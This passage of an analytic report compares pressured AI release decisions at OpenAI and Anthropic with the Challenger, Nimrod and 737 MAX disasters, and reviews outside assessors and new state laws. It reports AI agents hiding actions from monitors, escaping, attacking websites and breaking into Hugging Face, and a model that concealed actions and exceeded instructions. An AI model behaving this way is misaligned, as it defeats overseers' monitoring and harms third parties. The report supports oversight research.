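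The board committee is more independent than it was when Altman sat on it. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reports that in September 2024 OpenAI named four members who did not work for the company, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, joined the committee in September 2026. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said this publicly on his second day, so he seems unlikely to approve releases as a formality. But the published accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra do not mention the committee, so they do not show how it uses its power to delay a launch.

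### What outside reviewers can see

On 12 September Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, matching a pledge by Anthropic. These evaluators, known as embedded assessors, work inside a company instead of testing a model from outside.

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. Both worked under escort and on OpenAI's computers. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

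The pilot shows that outsiders can find faults that insiders have missed. OpenAI received a 61-page report on it, and the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, so the public had to trust OpenAI about how serious the remaining faults were.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a longer programme. The table draws on the terms collected by Mowshowitz.

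| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
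| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Under their agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot. But Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others.

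Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another, and that only two seemed allowed to speak to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who contacts it. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

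The critics are right about the wording of the promise. An ordinary employee can read internal messages and talk to colleagues without a manager's approval each time. OpenAI has good reasons to protect its trade secrets, but it already had them in September, when Altman made the promise.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October, sounds closer to what both companies had promised. It gives METR's staff office space, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic also told its employees to share information with them, except on some subjects, including the design of its models. How much METR can publish will be as important as its access.

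Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. They could discover that a model is more deceptive than OpenAI believed, but not that an executive approved it to meet a launch date. The closest thing planned to such a check is a second Transluce study in early 2027, which should include information on how test results affect release decisions. To detect rationalisation, an assessor would also need the draft safety cases and the Slack messages that people sent before the decision.

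OpenAI chose all four assessors itself, as it had for its earlier outside tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The four organisations have credible experts, and their work could better inform release decisions, but outsiders cannot yet learn much from it about how OpenAI makes those decisions.

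### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A few weeks before it announced the assessors, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI said they had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and denied firing them for raising concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

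The company was investigating a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Balesni said investigators suspected the information had passed through Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who had criticised safety cases and was helping METR investigate the July attack. Greenblatt denied being the source.

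Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation and communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app. Balesni had discussed with Greenblatt a proposal that companies not build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal. Some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. A company can reasonably object to that during work on secret systems, but Korbak called it normal security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

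Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, which she had once needed to do for recruitment. She had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access. She had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. Because the messages disappeared, it is harder for either side to prove what they contained. Companies do dismiss people for mishandling secrets, so it would be unfair to assume that OpenAI punished the researchers for dissent, but it would be as unfair to assume that they mishandled anything.

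The dismissals could discourage objections even if OpenAI was right. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company, that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The three have an interest in saying so, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested the claim. But it is plausible, because an employee who does not know what they did wrong cannot tell which conversations with outsiders are safe, so the cautious choice is to avoid them all.

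This matters more because of the terms for the new assessors. An employee who thinks a safety review was rushed might want to tell Apollo without first telling the company, and the rules make that difficult. OpenAI also lost people who had been helping to build its new procedures, including Wang, who had jointly led its work on safety cases. Many employees had concerns, and according to the letter, 394 had signed a petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on how staff may work with outside reviewers, as the letter asked.

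### Rules or public scrutiny?

OpenAI's written rules allowed it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but they do not seem to have required it to. The faults that Jain described, dishonesty and exceeding instructions, fall outside the three areas that the Preparedness Framework prioritises. After the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised that bad behaviour could block a launch, and its decision on Astra is evidence that it meant this. But it had not published a level of deception that would require it to block one.

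The company was also under intense scrutiny. In the week before the announcement, it had disclosed another escape and told *The New York Times* that its agents had targeted two American government websites. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. The company would have found it very hard to defend releasing a model known to hide its actions and ignore limits if anything had gone wrong. Altman had called for a slower pace two weeks earlier, so a launch would have made him look insincere.

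Two facts suggest that scrutiny was not the only reason for holding back. OpenAI had withdrawn its mathematics model before the public knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, although it did not have to give up a launch to do so. It also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, at about the time that California sued it over what the state's attorney general called a culture that "prioritizes growth" over safety. That release suggests that fear of criticism was not enough to stop a launch.

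The test results probably influenced OpenAI's decision to hold the model back in September 2026. The doubts about the GPT-4o update had rested on testers' impressions, but this time OpenAI had tests for the faults that worried it, and the new model did worse than the one already on sale. That result was harder to dismiss, and public scrutiny may have made dismissing it riskier.

Amodei's explanation of Anthropic's training delay is also ambiguous. He said that it was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. He may mean only that nothing new had gone wrong that month, since Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had hacked three organisations. He now wants regulators to be able to block releases and training runs when the risk is unacceptable.

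Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for withholding the model but argued that a private business should not be responsible for deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. His objection holds even if everyone involved in September acted well, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and announced the result, and could have approved the same model without breaking any published rule.

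## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the engineering disasters with the AI companies' releases, tests and rule changes. Several approvals had no fixed launch date, so the second column includes any promise or target that made approval harder to refuse.

| Case | Commitment in force | Warning available | Who could refuse | Reason given for approval | Outcome | Quality of evidence |
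|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Launch date; a major customer | Engineers' advice; damage on all four cold flights | Thiokol and NASA managers | Data inconclusive; backup seal would hold | Seven deaths | High: official inquiry, sworn testimony |
| Nimrod, 2004–05 | Savings target; fleet in constant use | Open hazards; a ruptured duct | Ministry team; QinetiQ | Hazard "Tolerable"; 30 years of flying | 14 deaths | High: official inquiry |
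| 737 MAX, 2012–17 | No simulator training | Slow pilot reaction; questions about one sensor | Boeing managers; FAA | Pilots would cope; MCAS part of an older system | 346 deaths | High: congressional inquiry, internal records |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | None known | OpenAI's advice against it | Joint safety board, which Microsoft bypassed | None published | Test went ahead | Medium: Microsoft's admission, press, testimony |
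| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | None documented | Rule requiring a review | Joint safety board | Lawyers had exempted it (disputed) | Murati sent it for review | Medium: conflicting accounts, some sworn |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Launch date | Staff complaints about a one-week test | OpenAI's leaders | A week was enough | Released; lawsuits pending | Low: mostly unnamed sources |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | No date known; daily use | Testers said it felt off | OpenAI's leaders | Users in the trial liked it | Withdrawn within days | Medium: company review, press interviews |
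| Anthropic's security standard, 2025 | Opus 4 launch | None published | Anthropic's board | Theft by insiders adds little risk | Standard narrowed eight days before launch | Medium: clear on wording, weak on motive |
| Opus 4.6 threshold, 2026 | Model launch | Five worrying survey answers | Anthropic's leaders | Staff thought it below the threshold | Released; METR later judged the risk very low | Medium: company report, outside review |
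| Rules tied to rivals, 2025–26 | Competition | None specific | Company leaders and boards | Rivals might go ahead anyway | Some duties now depend on rivals | Medium: clear on wording, weak on motive |
| OpenAI's agent tests, 2026 | Release schedule, according to employees | Message board; takeover of a server | Unclear | No need to stop; known flaws fixed | Break-in at Hugging Face | Medium: company report, unnamed employees |
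| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Planned October release | Worse test results than the previous model | OpenAI's leaders | None: they refused | Withheld | Low: mainly one company interview |

In these cases, every approval that led to deaths came after a warning. But large projects produce warnings constantly, and an investigator who knows how a case ended knows which one to look for, so the warning is weaker evidence of fault than it seems.

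In most of these cases, the people who could refuse approval were also responsible for meeting the commitment to launch. OpenAI's leaders were presumably in the same position, yet they withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so this arrangement doesn't by itself determine whether a launch goes ahead.

Boeing's commitment was in a contract, which makes it much easier to identify than the commitment behind OpenAI's agent tests. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed for a stock market listing. The filing gave OpenAI a reason to keep moving quickly, but nobody has shown that it influenced the staff who let the tests continue.

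The engineering cases may also look worse than the AI cases because investigators obtained more internal records. If Boeing had given the only account of the 737 MAX, outsiders would not know about the 2013 meeting minutes on what to call MCAS, and the case would look much more like an honest mistake.

### Five kinds of reason

The reasons people gave in these cases fall into five rough types. A reason of any type can be true, and its type does not show whether the person who gave it believed it.

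NASA trusted eroded seals because they had worked before, and the Nimrod's safety case likewise assumed that past success showed the aircraft was safe. This reasoning contributes to the normalisation of deviance, because each safe outcome becomes part of the standard for judging the next. Past success is good evidence if the system and its use have stayed the same and the record is long enough to reveal the danger. AI companies can seldom rely on it, because a new model is a different system from the one with the good record.

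The justification that "the rule does not apply" covers Boeing's description of MCAS as part of Speed Trim, the exemption Altman allegedly claimed for GPT-4 Turbo, and Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This justification supports structural secrecy because reviewers may never receive the question they are supposed to answer. Companies can also treat tests as exempt from the protections they apply to released products. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Testers may need to switch off a safeguard to measure what a model can do, but they then need another way to contain the model.

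Approvers can also say that the test is flawed, or that the evidence against approval is too weak to count. NASA asked Boisjoly for numbers he did not have, OpenAI discounted its testers' impressions, and Anthropic went back to the five employees whose survey answers were worrying. This helps reverse the burden of proof, so that objectors have to show the launch is unsafe. Almost every test has flaws, so it matters whether the approvers looked for them as hard when the results were good.

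The justification that "the risk is someone else's" takes two forms. Boeing left it to pilots to recognise and correct a false activation of MCAS. Anthropic and OpenAI have argued that if a rival drops its safeguards, the extra risk from relaxing their own may be small. The argument about rivals makes it easier to give in to pressure to launch, because it makes the benefit of waiting look doubtful while the loss from waiting remains certain. The argument would be stronger if the company had to show that its restraint made no difference, including to what its rivals did next.

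NASA waived its launch constraint six times while engineers looked for a repair, and the 737 MAX kept flying while Boeing rewrote MCAS, both on the reasoning that the fix would come later. This reasoning encourages ethical fading because people start to treat a present danger as an item on a schedule. Approving a system before its repair can be reasonable if someone has estimated the risk in the meantime and the approval expires on a fixed date, since a temporary exception with no expiry date can easily become the new standard.

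### Are AI companies repeating the pattern?

Barkett and colleagues argue that they are. Besides Challenger and the 737 MAX, they examine the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Operators there had used informal workarounds for minor faults for years. When a relief valve stuck open, the instrument readings were so confusing that the operators could not tell what was happening inside the reactor.

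Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms from these disasters and earlier research: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. They see all four in AI companies, which compete to release models, treat uneventful releases as proof of safety, separate safety teams from product teams, and enforce their own rules. Their most important claim is that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the mechanisms work through those processes. The Nimrod, which they do not discuss, is a good example.

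They also think AI companies are worse placed than NASA or Boeing, because mechanisms that "appeared singly" in the earlier disasters now appear together. This is hard to reconcile with their own summary, which says all four mechanisms enabled the pattern the three disasters share. Their argument about experience is better. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, while no leading AI company is much more than a decade old, so AI companies have less history against which to judge a departure from normal practice.

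Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot offer "a smoking gun" for AI, because the full record of a drift towards disaster exists only after the disaster. They also acknowledge that the resignations and policy changes they cite could also come from companies that are learning.

Failures in AI are also harder to measure. Engineers can measure how deeply gas has eaten into an O-ring, but they often cannot tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. Barkett and colleagues say this should increase concern, because people cannot correct problems they cannot see. But it also weakens the case that standards have slipped, because showing that they have requires a measurable standard.

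The third limit is that AI companies know more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did. They employ large safety teams, and some publish warnings about their own technology. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify. Companies held back some releases and training runs in 2026, which is some evidence against their argument, and none of their examples is a release that a company withheld. But a company's standards can drift lower without it approving everything, so one refusal does not refute the theory.

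The wider research supports the argument less than Barkett and colleagues suggest. The review of 33 papers that they cite, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), found recurring themes, including production pressure, leadership and a lack of bad consequences. But Sedlar and colleagues searched for papers that used the terms "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization", so most of the papers' writers probably already found the idea useful. The review shows that people in many industries find the concept helpful, but it does not show how common the process is.

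The evidence in those papers is also thin. Sedlar and colleagues say that most of them discuss ideas or reuse existing accounts, and that 21 rely on secondary data. One person coded the text, and nobody has tested the resulting model.

The review also found a difference between industries. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but only three discussed people becoming used to risk, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries. One possible reason is that withholding the right treatment may harm a patient as much as giving the wrong one, so a doctor who takes a shortcut may be trying to help. Anthropic's argument for not pausing alone has the same structure, because the company thinks stopping could be dangerous too. Pressure to proceed is therefore not always commercial, although a humane justification can conceal a commercial motive.

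### Pressured approvals that end well

Researchers rarely study a rushed approval that causes no harm, because nobody orders an inquiry and the company keeps its records private. According to one of the papers that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed, shortcuts rarely cause serious industrial accidents and often help organisations meet their targets. If so, the famous disasters are a very unusual sample of pressured decisions.

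Suppose an industry grants 1,000 safety approvals, 900 of them under pressure, and 1% end in disaster whether or not there was pressure. Investigators would find pressure in nine of the ten disasters, or 90%, even though it had no effect. If pressure tripled the risk to 3%, they would find it in 27 of 28 disasters, or 96%. Three or four famous cases are too few to distinguish 90% from 96%.

Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. Public accounts of refusals have the opposite bias, because a company has much more reason to publicise a launch it cancelled for safety than to describe one it nearly cancelled.

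A fair study would record the deadline, the evidence and the result for every approval a company made over several years, including the routine ones. Outsiders can already list public releases and rule changes, but they would need the company's help to list internal decisions, such as the restart of OpenAI's agent tests in July 2026.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Barkett and colleagues propose remedies for each mechanism but test none of them, and Sedlar and colleagues say they cannot recommend specific remedies based on their review. Most of the evidence on remedies therefore comes from experiments on related questions and from the cases themselves.

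The best-supported remedy is to have someone other than the organisation under review choose and pay the reviewers. This addresses the conflict of interest directly, and in Gujarat a package that included it cut false pollution readings by about 80%. Barkett and colleagues want AI assessors who can get access without a company's cooperation and publish what they find. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents independently of the FAA and the industry. The board usually starts work after an accident, though, while an AI assessor would have to reach a view before a release. The assessors now embedded at OpenAI are less independent than those Barkett and colleagues propose, because the company selected them. Boeing's reviewers under delegated certification were less independent still, because they were the company's own employees.

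Another proposal is to require positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release, and to let people who cannot ship the release stop it. This is meant to prevent the burden of proof from reversing. The evidence from AI companies is mixed. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. But Anthropic's rule for Opus 4.6 also required strong evidence, and the company accepted a survey of 16 employees. Someone other than the approver probably needs to decide what counts as strong evidence under such a rule.

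A premortem is an exercise in which a team works out, before a decision, how it could end in failure. It is meant to counter false assurance from past success. Barkett and colleagues cite an article by the psychologist Gary Klein in *Harvard Business Review* for the idea, but they give no evidence that premortems improve safety approvals. The nearest support comes from the experiments in which people took more precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. A premortem takes little effort, so it is worth trying, but a team that has already made up its mind could treat it as a formality.

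Requiring written answers to written objections should help with both structural secrecy and the reversed burden of proof. One reason to think so is that the Challenger inquiry found no reply in NASA's records to Leon Ray's 1979 memo about the booster joint. But the Boeing engineer who asked about faulty sensors got a wrong answer from a colleague. Barkett and colleagues also want objections to go to people outside the chain of managers who are under pressure, which seems more important than the reply itself. After an accident, investigators could also use the written answers to see what the approvers had known about gaps in the evidence.

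Confidential incident reporting aims to bring near misses to the attention of people who can act on them. Barkett and colleagues recommend copying the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is anonymous and does not assign blame. The value of such reporting depends on what staff think is worth reporting. Sedlar and colleagues describe a study that found that reports of anomalies declined before each of the two shuttle disasters, probably because people had come to see the problems as normal. Fewer reports can therefore mean that a system is becoming safer or that its staff have stopped noticing problems. Reporting also has to be easy. One hospital's system was so awkward and slow that common problems went unreported.

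Whistleblower protection works best against concealment and knowing overrides. It does much less about rationalisation, because people who believe a product is safe have nothing to report. Whistleblowers gave Congress the Boeing survey on undue pressure and accounts of the later simulator tests, but only after the crashes. This is evidence that protection can improve an investigation, but it does not show that protection prevents bad approvals.

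Any of these remedies could also make people too confident. Several papers in the review by Sedlar and colleagues warn that staff may treat a new safeguard as the solution to a problem and then take shortcuts elsewhere. The Nimrod's safety case had much the same effect.

### What the new laws leave to the companies

California and Illinois have turned parts of these proposals into law for the largest AI developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million and models trained with very large amounts of computing. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

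| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who sets the danger thresholds | The company | The company |
| Outside audit | Not required | Every year; the company chooses and pays the auditor |
| Changes to the safety framework | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Publish with reasons within 30 days |
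| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The main advance in the Illinois Act is its audit requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York, which has a similar law, requires an audit. The auditor will check whether the company complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency, including whether it followed its own framework. None of OpenAI's embedded assessors has the job of checking this. The audit does not cover the Act's rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

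The Illinois auditor must not have a financial interest in the company, and the fee must not depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but the auditor will still have a client. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, changing how agents were paid made no clear difference to their bias. The law lacks the random assignment, central payment and repeat checks that the Gujarat researchers used. The company can redact trade secrets and other sensitive details from the published report, and state officials are entitled only to a redacted copy.

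The auditor also judges the company against the company's own framework, so a company that sets its thresholds too high, or relaxes them before a launch, can still pass. The company must publish its reasons for a change within 30 days, which should help outsiders compare them with what was happening at the time. However, Anthropic published its reasons when it narrowed its security standard in 2025, and those reasons did not make clear whether the launch had prompted the change.

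Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is fair, since a company should not be penalised for an honest scientific mistake. But it means the ban covers concealment, and covers rationalisation only when the belief was unreasonable. A well-argued approval would probably be lawful even if the people who gave it had talked themselves into it.

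Most near misses fall outside the duty to report incidents. Some categories require death or injury, and another requires harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified, but the alert that OpenAI's staff investigated two weeks earlier almost certainly would not have.

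The laws do cover some risks inside the companies. Both require developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Gioino quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, as telling reporters in September 2026 that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". The summaries could help with this problem, but they can reveal little if the assessments were weak.

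Illinois also requires companies to provide an anonymous reporting channel for employees responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents. The company must tell the employee who made a report each month what it has done about it, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. This comes close to the written answer that Barkett and colleagues want. The Act protects disclosures to officials, to managers and to colleagues with authority over the problem. It does not mention journalists or outside assessors, so an employee who confided in an embedded assessor might have to rely on other laws for protection.

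The penalties are small compared with the commitments they would have to outweigh. The maximum for a first violation is about the same as the discount Boeing agreed to give on a single aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training. If Tenbrunsel and Messick's laboratory results carry over to companies, a penalty this small could even encourage executives to treat compliance as a business calculation. A published finding that a company broke its own rules might harm it more than the fine.

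An earlier version of California's law was stronger. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that caused harm. In an analysis, the California State Assembly called the amended bill a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

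The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws, which generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Much of the evidence regulators receive in Europe will therefore also come from the company that wants to release the model.
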